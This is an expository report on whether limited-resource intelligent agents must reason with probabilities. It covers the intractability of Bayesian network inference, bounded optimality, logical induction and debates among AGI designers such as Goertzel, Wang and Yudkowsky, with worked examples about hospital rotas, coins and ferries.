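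*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the proof encodes a logic puzzle in a network. Suppose a hospital must put each of 100 doctors on days or nights, subject to many rules like "Ann works days, or Ben works days, or Carol works nights". The network represents each doctor's shift as a fair coin toss. It also has a variable for each rule, which is true exactly when the shifts satisfy that rule. These feed into a chain of variables, each of which is true exactly when all the rules so far are satisfied. The probability that the last variable in the chain is true equals the number of valid rotas divided by 2<sup>100</sup>. A fast way to calculate this probability would therefore also be a fast way to count the valid rotas, and so to find out whether one exists, which is one of the hard problems in question.

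In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate answers are NP-hard too. According to *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, a section of an AI textbook, this holds even if the estimates only have to be off by less than 0.5. To see why, suppose a fast program could make such estimates for the rota. We tell it that all the rules are satisfied and ask how likely it is that Ann works days. The estimate must be above 0.5 if she works days in every valid rota, since the true answer is then 1, and below 0.5 if she works days in none. So we put her on days if the estimate is above 0.5 and on nights otherwise, add this to the rules, and go on to Ben. After 100 questions every doctor has a shift. If any valid rota exists, this one is valid, and it can be checked quickly.

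Random sampling has the same problem. Huggins notes that no fast randomised algorithm can give good approximations with high probability in every network, unless another widely believed conjecture is false. The sampler at the clinic, which discards simulated patients who don't match the evidence, would here discard every rota that broke a rule. If no valid rota existed, it would run for ever. This is a general problem for sampling methods. Dagum and Chavez (1993) observe in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that even finding out whether the required number of samples is finite is NP-hard.

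### When inference is feasible

These results are about the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* states that Cooper's theorem assumes the network can have any form and any of its variables can serve as evidence. Inference can be fast in networks with a simpler structure. Suppose each day's weather depends only on the previous day's, and someone wants the chance of rain on day 100. Adding up every possible history of the first 99 days would take 2<sup>99</sup> terms. Working forward a day at a time takes two multiplications a day, about 200 in all, and gives exactly the same answer.

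The difficulty of approximate inference depends on a network's probabilities as well as its shape. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997), the hardness of approximation applies to networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. The rota network relies on such probabilities, since each rule is certainly true or certainly false once the shifts are fixed. Huggins describes the condition under which Dagum and Luby's randomised algorithm is fast. Each value of each variable has a ratio between its highest and lowest probabilities across all possible values of its parents, and the largest of these ratios must not grow too quickly with the size of the network. The ratio is 10 for a positive result at the clinic, about 9 for a negative one, and infinite in the rota network, where the lowest probability is 0.

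Sampling from a posterior may sometimes be easier for an agent than stating its probabilities. Huggins mentions that, under reasonable assumptions, there are distributions that a computer can sample from quickly but whose probabilities it can't calculate quickly. This favours the view of credences as propensities to sample, at least for agents that can act on samples.

So the theorems of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby rule out a fast inference procedure that works on every network. An agent could still use explicit inference if its world is mostly like the weather and seldom like the rota, or if it builds models simple enough for the computation it has available.

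### Whether as-if inference avoids the problem

Someone who defends only the as-if claim may think these results don't apply to it, because they seem to concern only agents that calculate. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford took this position on human reasoning. They argued that people can behave well without calculating the best behaviour, just as birds can fly without knowing aerodynamics.

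The reply in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) is that intractability belongs to the function that turns inputs into outputs, whatever method an agent uses to compute it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A probabilistic model of some ability specifies a function, which gives the right output for every input.
2. If that function is NP-hard, no algorithm of any kind computes it in a realistic time for all inputs.
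3. People exercise the ability in seconds.
4. Therefore, their behaviour doesn't match the model on all inputs.

The second step assumes the widely believed conjecture about NP-hard problems. If the conjecture is true, the step applies to neural networks and unconscious processes as much as to pencil-and-paper calculation. Some researchers have claimed that physical systems can exceed this limit, for instance that soap films quickly settle into the shortest network of lines joining a set of points, but van Rooij and colleagues report that such claims have never held up.

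Evolution or learning can't avoid this problem by working out every answer in advance for an agent to retrieve. Nobody can store an answer to every possible input, and people understand sentences and scenes that neither they nor their ancestors ever encountered. Amortised inference faces the same difficulty. A trained network that always answers after a fixed, modest number of steps can't give the exact posterior for every rota puzzle, however long it was trained.

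If people use heuristics, quick methods that usually come close to the right answer, as many psychologists say, then they compute a different function from the one in the model, and the two predict different behaviour on infinitely many inputs. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, therefore recommend changing the model instead of adding a heuristic to it. Calling the heuristic an approximation helps only if its error is bounded, and Dagum and Luby's result rules out any useful bound for Bayesian networks in general. A claim that a particular function is hard to compute but easy to approximate therefore needs proof.

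Van Rooij and colleagues would keep probabilistic models of thought but restrict their inputs, since a theory of how people think needn't claim that they can handle every conceivable situation. Take a model in which a doctor names the most probable combination of diseases, given a patient's symptoms. With 40 possible diseases there are 2<sup>40</sup> combinations, about a trillion. If the doctor considers only combinations of at most two diseases, there are 821. When a patient's most probable combination contains no more than two diseases, she gives the same answer as the full model, as if she had searched all trillion combinations. When it contains three or more, she gives a different answer.

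This argument defeats the as-if claim in its strongest form, which requires an agent's policy to match a probabilistic reasoner's in every history it could meet. It has less force against a claim limited to ordinary circumstances. Intractability results describe how difficulty increases as problems grow without limit, and the inputs on which an agent goes wrong could all be larger or stranger than any it encounters. Defenders of the as-if claim can therefore keep it by specifying which inputs they mean and showing that the function restricted to those inputs is tractable. The doctor example also shows that tractability doesn't favour implicit methods, since a doctor who compares the 821 combinations by Bayes' rule is using explicit inference on a smaller problem.

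### Bounded optimality

If the ideal is out of reach, a designer needs another standard for choosing between programs. Russell and Subramanian propose bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected utility in the given environments:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(l, M, E)$$

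Here *M* is the machine and 𝓛<sub>*M*</sub> is the set of programs it can run. **E** is the set of environments, and *p*(*E*) is the probability of environment *E*. *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the utility that results when the machine runs program *l* in environment *E*, and "argmax" gives the program with the largest sum.

The older standard of perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment, and usually no program can find it in time. Some program always meets the standard of bounded optimality, however. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold only finitely many programs (the number has about 20 million digits), and at least one of them must have the best average results in tournament chess, though nobody knows which one.

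An intermediate proposal is to choose the best sequence of computations before each decision, taking into account the time that thinking takes. But working out which computations are worth doing also takes time, and it's often harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by having the designer compare whole programs in advance.

An exact Bayesian program can do worse than a simpler one when time is limited. Suppose a hospital computer must choose a treatment before a deadline, and a wrong or late choice scores 0. The exact program checks all trillion possible combinations of 40 diseases at a billion a second, which takes 18 minutes, and it chooses correctly for 95% of patients. A checklist program picks the treatment that matches the most alarming symptom, which takes a second and is right for 80%. A third program runs the checklist first and then the exact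 calculation, and at the deadline it acts on the best answer it has finished.

| Program | Deadline after 1 hour | Deadline after 1 minute | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.95 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Checklist | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Checklist, then exact calculation | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

With a one-minute deadline, the checklist scores 0.80 and the exact calculation scores 0, although the checklist contains no probabilities. On a computer a thousand times faster, the exact calculation would take about a second and score higher than the checklist. When the deadline is uncertain, the best of the three programs uses both methods. The exact calculation finishes in time for 39% of patients, and the program uses the checklist for the rest.

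Russell and Subramanian prove results of this kind for programs built from a fixed set of procedures. Running the single best procedure that finishes in time is optimal if the deadline is known, but a sequence of increasingly slow and accurate procedures can do better if the deadline is uncertain. They simulated a machine that uses neural networks to read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

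A limited agent may still do better with probabilities, even though the checklist won the comparison. If a fourth program applied Bayes' rule to the 821 combinations of at most two diseases, finished in under a second and was right for 93% of patients, it would beat the checklist under every deadline in the table. Whether the bounded-optimal program uses explicit inference therefore depends on which programs fit on the machine, as well as on the definition of bounded optimality.

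### Who holds the probabilities

The definition of bounded optimality uses probabilities, but the analyst who evaluates the program supplies them. These include *p*(*E*), the distribution of deadlines and the success rates of 95% and 80%. The computer need not contain any of these numbers. Russell and Subramanian treat each procedure as a black box, and the analyst knows only its running time and expected reward. In their section on learning, an algorithm outside the agent estimates these rewards from training episodes.

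Defining bounded optimality by *expected* utility therefore doesn't imply that a bounded-optimal agent must reason with probabilities. Legg and Hutter's highest-scoring policy had to match a probabilistic reasoner who shared the evaluator's weights. Bounded optimality doesn't guarantee even that, because the matching policy may be too slow for the machine. Russell and Subramanian warn that the best programs may be "rather arcane". They also suspect, but admit they can't prove, that programs which would eventually calculate the right answer are poor starting points for finding the best fast ones.

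The computer scientist Sanmay Das thinks bounded optimality is the right goal for designers but sees two difficulties with it. It isn't obvious which problems the analyst should expect the agent to face, and finding the best program for them is usually intractable. The analyst has the same limits as the agent, and so can seldom prove that a program is the best.

Russell and Subramanian offer a looser standard that eases the second difficulty. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, its worst-case results in sufficiently complex environments are at least as good as those of any other program on the original machine. They also show that an agent facing an unknown deadline can run a program designed for a one-second deadline, then one designed for two seconds, then four, and so on. On a machine about four times as fast, this sequence does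 at least as well as a program built for the actual deadline. Das's worry about which problems to expect remains, and it matters most for general intelligence because a general agent's problems are the hardest to list in advance.

### Logical induction

Bounded optimality evaluates actions and doesn't specify what credences a limited agent should have. Logical induction is an attempt to specify them for claims the agent could in principle settle by thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked on it at MIRI, describe it as a market.

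While a slow deductive process proves theorems one after another, the reasoner publishes a daily price for a share in every sentence of a formal language, such as "this program will output 0", and will buy or sell at that price. A share pays £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price is the reasoner's credence, so 50p means a credence of 0.5.

A trader is any strategy for buying and selling that a computer can work out in polynomial time. It can exploit bad prices using any reasonably fast method for spotting patterns, but not one that needs an enormous calculation. A trader's losses must also never exceed some fixed amount, however the unsettled sentences turn out. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits from its prices over time.

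Suppose the reasoner always prices a share in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 20p. As far as anyone knows, about a tenth of the digits are sevens, so a trader that sells these shares gains 10p on each on average. Each sale puts 80p at risk until someone calculates the digit, so a trader with £8 to lose can have only ten sales outstanding at once. If it stakes only a small part of its remaining money each time, a bad run won't ruin it, and its profits grow without limit. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion can't allow this, so its prices for late digits must approach 10p, unless there is a fast method for predicting them, which traders would use and the prices would have to reflect.

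The criterion also makes credences consistent with one another before anyone has proved the sentences involved. Suppose a program can output 0 or 1 on each input, and the reasoner prices a share in each answer at 60p, where a share pays £1 if its answer is correct. Without running the program, a trader can sell one share in each answer for a total of £1.20 and will owe at most £1. If the reasoner kept making this mistake on new inputs, the trader's profits would have no limit, so the two prices must eventually add up to about £1 or less.

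But the reasoner may make any finite number of such mistakes, because they cost it only a finite amount. It may be badly incoherent on any particular day, and it becomes fully coherent only in the limit. As the number of days goes to infinity, the price of every theorem approaches £1, the price of every contradiction approaches zero, and the prices of related sentences come to obey the axioms.

Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement by itself. As *Inductive Coherence* points out, a reasoner could assign arbitrary credences to a claim about a program until it finished running the program, then switch to 0 or 1, and still be coherent in the limit. Its credences about programs too slow to run would be useless. Logical induction is a stronger requirement because traders can exploit a pattern across many sentences while each one is still unproved.

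Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can satisfy the criterion. It stores explicit credences, but it finds them by searching for prices that the traders can't exploit, not by applying Bayes' rule to a prior. A reasoner can therefore meet a demanding standard and store credences without conditionalizing on evidence. The algorithm isn't a practical design for an agent, because it uses its resources inefficiently, its guarantees may take an extremely long time to hold, and it has no method for selecting which questions to work on.

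That last gap matters for intelligence. Icard quotes Alan Turing's 1950 remark that a logical system permits a great many steps at each stage, and that choosing well among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, though neither need break a rule of logic. A logical inductor improves its credences about every sentence in the language at once, whereas a doctor with a patient waiting needs to improve the few that affect the treatment.

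### Whether closer to coherence is better

The Dutch book and accuracy arguments compare incoherent credences with coherent ones. They don't directly show that a small amount of incoherence is better than a large amount, or that a limited agent that can't be coherent should get as close as it can. The statistician I. J. Good suggested a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners as early as 1950.

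The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have tried to fill this gap. They argue that coming closer to coherence can bring more of the benefits of full coherence, namely smaller sure losses and greater accuracy, as long as the agent measures its incoherence suitably and reduces it in the right way. For example, the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather could move straight towards the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, and stop halfway at 0.55 and 0.55. Its sure loss would fall from 20p to 10p, and its squared error from 0.52 to 0.505, whatever the weather.

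Moving in another direction can reduce incoherence but make the credences less accurate. Credences of 0.15 in rain and 0.9 in dry weather add up to 1.05, so the sure loss is only 5p. If it rains, however, the squared error is 1.53, almost three times what it was at the start. Reducing incoherence therefore reliably improves credences only along certain paths, and to follow one, an agent has to know roughly where the nearest coherent credences are.

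Measures of incoherence can also disagree. Suppose a second agent has a credence of 0.12 in each of ten horses, exactly one of which will win. Its credences add up to 1.2, as the original agent's do, so a bookmaker selling tickets that pay £1 can take 20p from either. Measured by this loss, the two agents are equally incoherent. Another measure is the distance to the nearest coherent credences, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes needed. This distance is 0.14 for the original agent's weather credences and 0.06 for the horses, so by this measure the second agent is less than half as incoherent.

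An agent also can't use the same computing power for both coherence and something else. The agent that starts at 0.6 and 0.6 could use its time to reach 0.5 and 0.5, with a squared error of 0.50. Or it could read a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time and carelessly adopt credences of 0.85 in the forecast weather and 0.3 in the alternative. These add up to 1.15, so a bookmaker could take 15p from it, but its average squared error would be 0.33. If the agent has time for only one, and no bookmaker will exploit its incoherence, it should read the forecast.

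## The dispute among designers of general artificial intelligence

In about 2007, Goertzel asked a mailing list on artificial general intelligence what happens to the case for probability theory when an agent has limited resources. Among all systems with a certain amount of computing power, is the most intelligent one always the one whose reasoning comes closest to probability theory? The question suggests this argument:

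1. With unlimited computation, probability theory is the best way to reason under uncertainty, as Cox and de Finetti argued.
2. Real systems can't always afford to reason in the best way.
3. Among systems with equal resources, the one whose reasoning comes closest to the best way is the most intelligent.
4. Therefore, the most intelligent of these systems is the one whose reasoning comes closest to probability theory.

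The third premise is the doubtful one, because the theorems don't rank imperfect reasoners. Suppose the fastest route from a village to a hospital crosses a bridge and then follows a motorway. If a flood closes the bridge, the fastest remaining route may avoid the motorway too, so a driver who stays as close as possible to the original route may arrive later than necessary.

"Closest" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a system's steps or to its answers.

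### When a probabilistic program is worth its cost

Yudkowsky replied that a program that reasons with probabilities is rarely the best use of a limited computer. If a programmer knows the task is solving Sudoku puzzles, a specialised Sudoku solver will do better. If she knows the exact puzzle and its solution, she can write a program that just prints it. The best program therefore depends on what the programmer is uncertain about. When she knows the statistical structure of a problem, as at the clinic, she can write a fixed probability calculation for that problem alone.

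He thought a general probabilistic reasoner becomes worthwhile when the programmer understands part of the environment, is extremely uncertain about the rest, and believes the rest has structure to find. In his view, these rare circumstances define work on general AI. The programmer needs the partial understanding to connect the program's discoveries to her goal. If she wants the program to feed starving children, she must know enough about children to make it recognise them. The program can then discover food, which she never told it about, and work out that giving the children food would help.

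Yudkowsky admitted that this was an intuition he couldn't state precisely. He could justify one simple step. If a program uses probabilities, a programmer who thinks an event is 90% likely will want the program to represent it as 90% likely. But whether the program should use probabilities was the point in dispute. He had tried to solve the general problem in 2006 and put it aside because the solution seemed to need a fairly sophisticated mind whose parts he didn't know how to specify.

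He suggested beginning with smaller problems. A researcher could calculate how much a programmer should expect to gain from a program with an uninformative prior, one that favours no possibility over another for lack of knowledge. The researcher could then do the same for a Bayesian network whose connections the programmer doesn't know, and then for wider and wider classes of environment. He didn't think anyone could do this for Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. It considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives shorter ones more weight.

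Suppose the programmer thinks every possible bias of a bent coin is equally likely, and the program has to guess each toss. If it always guesses heads, she expects it to be right half the time. If it applies Bayes' rule to the tosses so far and guesses the more probable side, she expects it to be right 67% of the time on the second toss and 73% on the eleventh. She would expect a program given the coin's actual bias to average 75%. So she expects to gain from a program that works out probabilities she couldn't have given it.

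However, a program that guesses whichever side has come up more often does exactly as well. The calculation justifies learning from the tosses, but it doesn't show that the program must use probabilities to do so. Yudkowsky's conditions have the same weakness. They explain why someone would want a program that discovers structure, but neural networks and evolutionary search can do that too. To show that general intelligence requires explicit probabilistic inference, he would also have to show that these alternatives need more resources or achieve less.

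The probabilistic program does gain an advantage if the stakes change, as they did with the biopsies. If a correct guess of tails becomes worth three times as much as a correct guess of heads, the probabilistic program switches to tails after seeing seven heads and three tails, while the program that follows the majority still guesses heads. An agent whose stakes vary therefore has a reason to track proportions, although it could do this with two counts, without general rules for combining probabilities.

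### Loosemore's suggestion

Loosemore raised the possibility that tidy systems of this kind could never become fully intelligent. He asked Wang to suppose that human intelligence emerges from many interacting elements, each containing numbers that nobody can interpret as probabilities or anything similar, and that the mind works this way because no tidier system could be fully intelligent.

In Loosemore's illustration, concepts are active and respond to whatever other concepts are in short-term memory. Someone asked "Are all ravens black?" would normally say yes. But if a psychologist is asking, the same person may suspect a request for bizarre counterexamples and think of a raven that has had white paint spilled on it. The answer then depends less on the numbers stored in the concept of a raven than on who is asking. Loosemore doubted that any manageable probabilistic theory could describe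 such a mechanism without losing something, and Wang agreed.

They disagreed about what would follow. Wang said he wasn't trying to copy the human mind in detail, only to build a system that follows the same general principles. He thought handling uncertainty was a small but necessary part of a general intelligence. He also thought messy-looking concepts might obey some kind of logic at a deeper level, though one very different from mathematical logic and probability theory.

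Goertzel restated the suggestion to say that a system with limited resources might be able to choose actions in a "probabilistically sensible" way only if its internal workings rely on nonlinear dynamics rather than probability theory. (In a nonlinear system, effects aren't proportional to their causes.) He doubted this. His restatement also changed the suggestion, because it assumes that an intelligent system's behaviour makes sense in terms of probability. It therefore includes a form of the as-if claim but contradicts the explicit-inference claim. In his version, Loosemore didn't say whether the behaviour would fit any probabilistic reasoner.

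When Loosemore asked for his reasons, Goertzel said that probability theory, with added heuristics, models some aspects of human thought reasonably well, especially reasoning about facts that people can state. He also saw growing evidence that Bayesian inference can emerge from networks of simulated neurons that communicate by brief pulses. Other aspects of thought seemed to fit probability theory poorly, including learning physical skills, directing attention and being creative.

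Loosemore answered that all of this was consistent with his suggestion being either true or false. In his view, cognitive scientists had modelled reasoning in this way only for hand-picked examples, and the fields Goertzel cited had no consistent account of what probability does in the mind. He wouldn't have been surprised to find Bayesian mechanisms in networks of neurons, but he saw almost no evidence that they matter at the level of concepts.

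He was right that Goertzel's evidence doesn't settle the matter, since tidy probabilistic behaviour can come from an untidy mechanism. But his suggestion is hard to test because no number of failed systems could prove it, although one fully intelligent system with interpretable probabilities would refute it. His only stated reason for expecting tidy systems to fail was a guess that they can never learn the vague concepts that intelligence depends on.

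### Goertzel's mixed design

Goertzel's observations about human thought led him to use probability theory in only some parts of his design:

| Task | Method |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about stated knowledge | Probability theory |
| Learning procedures | Evolutionary search, combined with probabilistic modelling |
| Recognising patterns in perception | A search for patterns at several levels, with probabilistic reasoning and evolutionary search for unusually hard cases |
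| Directing attention | A simulated economy, using the results of probabilistic learning where available |
| Understanding itself | A statistical search for patterns in the system's own activity |

The part that reasons about stated knowledge became Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which grew out of PTL, the method Goertzel had tried on Hempel's paradox. PLN attaches probabilities to statements and combines them by general rules, so it performs explicit inference.

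One of its basic rules estimates how often *A*s are *C*s from how each relates to some third thing, *B*:

$$P(C \mid A) = P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A) + P(C \mid \text{not } B)\,\bigl(1 - P(B \mid A)\bigr)$$

For example, let *A* be nurses, *B* people who work nights and *C* people who sleep badly. Suppose half of nurses work nights, and 60% of all night workers sleep badly. Suppose 20% of the whole workforce work nights and 28% sleep badly, so 20% of day workers sleep badly. The rule then estimates that 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 40% of nurses sleep badly.

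The rule needs only four stored numbers, but it assumes that nurses on nights sleep as well as other people on nights, and that nurses on days sleep as well as other people on days. A system that has no data on nurses' sleep can't check this. The assumption keeps the calculation small, but it doesn't follow from probability theory.

PLN also records how settled its estimates are. In *what is probability?*, a mailing-list exchange, Goertzel writes that a single number isn't necessarily the best description of a system's degree of belief. He uses "indefinite probabilities", each of which consists of an interval, a number of future observations, and the probability that the system's estimate will lie within the interval after that many observations.

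Suppose an agent starts by treating every possible proportion of positive cases as equally likely, then sees three positives in four cases. Its estimate of the proportion is now 0.67, and there is a 90% probability that after ten more cases the estimate will lie between 0.50 and 0.875. If the agent had instead seen 300 positives in 400 cases, its estimate would be 0.75, and ten more cases could not move it outside the range from 0.73 to 0.76. The agent can use these intervals to see that ten more cases could change the first estimate considerably but not the second.

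### Approximating the ideal

The argument about limited resources came up again in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a discussion of how a machine should reason. Goertzel said that the assumptions of Cox's theorem and de Finetti's Dutch book arguments don't hold for real agents. Cox's theorem assumes that an agent reaches the same estimate by every route to a conclusion, and Goertzel thought that only a mind with arbitrarily much computing power could do so.

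The example of the nurses shows why this is difficult. Suppose 20% of all workers have young children and half of those parents sleep badly, while 30% of nurses have young children. If *B* is parents of young children instead of night workers, the same rule estimates that 31% of nurses sleep badly, compared with 40% before. To reconcile the two estimates correctly, the system needs the share of people who sleep badly in each of four groups: night workers and day workers, each with and without young children. Every further characteristic doubles the number of groups, so twenty characteristics produce over a million. A system can therefore reason explicitly with probabilities and still violate Cox's assumption constantly.

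Muehlhauser replied that probability theory is an ideal that finite beings can approximate. He said that science succeeded because it came closer to this ideal than earlier methods such as faith and tradition. He would program an AI with computable approximations of Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory so that it could build an accurate model of reality.

Goertzel called this an act of faith, because no one had proved which way of reasoning is best when resources are very limited. He also rejected Muehlhauser's account of science, which he thought left out its social side. Muehlhauser's claim that science succeeds because it approximates probability theory is also circular unless there is a way to measure how closely a method approximates the theory without looking at how well the method works.

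Their disagreement narrowed. Muehlhauser accepted that no machine will use Solomonoff induction itself, and said his point was about what is optimal with infinite computation. Goertzel denied only that Bayesian and Solomonoff-inspired tools were all-powerful. He supposed that PLN, a component of the OpenCog system he was then building, counts as Bayesian. Another OpenCog component learned small programs, and favoured short ones for reasons inspired by Solomonoff's theory.

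Goertzel also distinguished two beliefs that he thought people held too strongly. One is that rational methods such as probability theory are the right way to solve problems in principle. The other is that explicitly using them is a good tactic in practice. Someone can hold either without the other. Muehlhauser made the related point that if training analysts to avoid cognitive biases would make their project less valuable, the rational choice is not to train them. In this example and in Yudkowsky's about Sudoku, probability theory helps a person choose a method, which can be of any kind.

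In 2013 Goertzel published a theorem that partly filled the gap he had complained about. Building on work by the mathematicians Maurice Dupré and Frank Tipler, he argued that if an agent's plausibilities are approximately consistent, they approximately obey the rules of probability. This answers the objection that Cox's result is irrelevant to any agent that is even slightly inconsistent.

The theorem doesn't show that an agent with limited resources should try to be approximately consistent, or that the most consistent agent is the most intelligent. Like Cox's theorem, it assumes that the agent assigns numerical plausibilities. The usefulness of an approximate guarantee also depends on how errors build up. If each step in a chain of reasoning can inflate a number by 1%, 100 steps can inflate it to about 2.7 times its correct value.

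Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) disagree in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* about whether AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score, is intelligent. Wang says it isn't, because his definition of intelligence requires a system to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. He adds that his own system, NARS, is fundamentally different from AIXI and doesn't approximate it. Muehlhauser replies that his definition, the efficient use of resources to achieve goals, covers both kinds of system if anyone can make them work. Premise 3 of the argument starts from the wrong ideal under Wang's definition, while Muehlhauser's leaves open whether approximating AIXI is a good strategy.

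In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar criticism of "strong Bayesianism", the view that the ideal Bayesian reasoner is the standard by which to understand less capable agents. He described a machine that is an enormous lookup table containing the best action for every series of observations it could meet in the next million years. It would behave like an ideal agent for that time, but nobody would learn much about thinking by studying it. Ngo argued that the ideal Bayesian has the same defect, because considering every way the universe could be and working out what each would lead to is a different activity from thinking, even if the results would agree given infinite time.

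A defender can reply that an ideal can be a useful standard for judging results even if it doesn't describe how they are produced. Information theory, for example, sets a limit on how far a program can compress data on average. Engineers compare their programs with this limit without having to believe that a good program is a slowed-down version of a perfect one. Ngo's criticism therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky's use of probability theory as a check on other methods. The criticism applies more strongly to Muehlhauser's plan to build approximations of Solomonoff induction, because a method that becomes perfect with infinite computation may be poor with a realistic amount.

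However, the reply is also limited, because a standard is useful only where people can work out what it requires. They can do that for a coin or a disease test, but not for an agent that has to deal with everything it might encounter.

### Wang's case against Bayesianism

Wang also has objections that don't concern the amount of computation required. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, which summarises the conclusions of several of his papers, he argues that Bayesianism has no general rule for revising beliefs, that measuring the support for a belief properly takes two numbers, and that probability theory can't provide a foundation for artificial general intelligence.

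NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, derives its two numbers from counts of evidence. If *w* is the total amount of evidence about a statement and *w*<sup>+</sup> is the amount in its favour, then the frequency *f* and the confidence *c* are

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w + 1}$$

Frequency measures how much of the evidence is positive, and confidence measures how much evidence there is. Confidence is 0.5 after one case, 0.9 after nine and 0.99 after 99, but it never reaches 1, because further evidence could always change the frequency. The 1 in the formula is adjustable. Goertzel has replaced it with a constant he calls a "personality parameter", and a system with a larger constant needs more evidence to become confident.

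Suppose NARS is evaluating the statement that a ferry leaves on time. One source reports three on-time departures out of four, and another reports one out of one.

| Evidence | Positive | Total | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Second source | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The system adds the counts and recalculates the frequency and confidence. This is correct as long as the two sources didn't observe the same departure. The combined frequency is much closer to 0.75 than to 1.00 because the first source has four times as much evidence as the second. The combined confidence is higher than that of either source. An agent that stored only the two frequencies couldn't calculate these results. It might average the frequencies to 0.875, which would give one departure as much influence as four.

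Wang is right that a single credence isn't enough to combine evidence in this way. But a Bayesian agent needn't store only a single credence. Like the machine that predicted tosses of a bent coin, it can keep the two counts. In fact the two approaches agree closely here. When NARS needs one number to decide with, it uses an expectation,

$$e = c\left(f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{w^+ + \tfrac{1}{2}}{w + 1}$$

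which for the ferry is 4.5/6, or 0.75. This is exactly the answer that Bayes' rule gives a reasoner whose prior slightly favours proportions near 0 and 1. If the constant in the confidence formula were 2 instead of 1, the expectation would be (*w*<sup>+</sup> + 1)/(*w* + 2), the formula that the coin machine used. For this kind of question, NARS performs implicit inference in this report's terms, whatever its designer says about probability.

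Wang would resist that description, because he doesn't think the system can infer anything definite about the future from a frequency. His course notes, *Artificial General Intelligence*, define the probability of a statement as the value that its frequency approaches in the long run, if there is one. The system can't tell from the frequency so far whether such a value exists. For example, if one positive case is followed by two negatives, four positives, eight negatives, and so on, the frequency is 0.71 after 7 cases, 0.33 after 15, 0.68 after 31 and 0.33 after 63, and it never settles. A Bayesian can reply that a credence needn't be a long-run frequency, and that an agent can have a prior that includes such patterns. The coin machine's prior doesn't include them, so the machine would do no better than NARS.

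The match is also harder to establish for other kinds of inference. NARS can infer that two categories are related from their relations to a third. *My development of a correspondence between NARS and probability*, by a member of a mailing list, tries to derive this step from probability theory by looking for a distribution that reproduces the NARS calculation. It finds that the requirements leave no freedom in choosing the distribution, and that an earlier formula was almost certainly wrong. Even a complete correspondence would show only that NARS behaves as if it used probabilistic inference.

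Wang's strongest objection is that conditionalization can't give credence to a possibility the agent hadn't thought of, because it only moves credence among possibilities the agent already has. In *Attempt to overcome difficulties with implicit knowledge in Bayesian updates?* (2025), Wang argues that when the set of possibilities grows, one can only redefine a probability distribution, not extend it. If a die turns out to have a seventh outcome, he says, there is no easy way to adjust the old distribution locally.

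This is somewhat too strong. An agent that had given each face a probability of 1/6 could assign 5% to the seventh outcome and divide the other 95% equally among the original six, which gives each of them 15.8%. One new number is enough if the relative chances of the old outcomes stay the same. But Bayes' rule doesn't supply the 5%, and those relative chances may change, since a seven might mean someone has swapped the die. The agent could have reserved some credence for "something else" from the start, but it couldn't have said what that possibility predicted.

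A system that counts evidence for each statement separately doesn't have to redistribute anything. Suppose a die shows each of its six faces ten times in 60 throws, and then shows a seven. If the system doesn't go back over the earlier throws, it can add the statement "the die shows a seven" with one positive case out of one, which gives it a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The six old statements each have a frequency of 0.16 and a confidence of 0.98. The frequencies add up to almost 2, whereas coherent credences about the next throw can't add up to more than 1. After another 60 throws without a seven, the new statement's frequency falls to 0.016.

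Wang accepts this kind of inconsistency as a consequence of working with limited resources. *NARS as an AGI* explains that such a system can't consider all its past experience when it evaluates a conclusion, only the evidence it has been able to collect. It therefore counts a conclusion as valid if the available evidence supports it. NARS usually can't find a unique correct answer, and instead looks for a reasonable one within the time and memory it has.

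In the die example, NARS takes account of a new possibility with almost no computation, but for a while it would be easy to exploit if it bet by its frequencies. A Bayesian agent avoids that risk by revising seven probabilities together, which is easy for a die but much harder for a large network of connected beliefs. The better method for an agent depends on how often it meets possibilities it hadn't considered and how much it can lose before it gathers enough evidence about them.

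## What capable behaviour implies about inner structure

NARS and a Bayesian agent can give the same answer to a question about a ferry while working quite differently inside. The answer alone wouldn't show which system gave it, and watching them for longer might not either. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about whether behaviour alone can show that a system is intelligent.

### Block's table

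In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defended psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing behind it. According to this doctrine, two systems could respond identically in every situation, including situations neither will ever meet, but only one might be intelligent.

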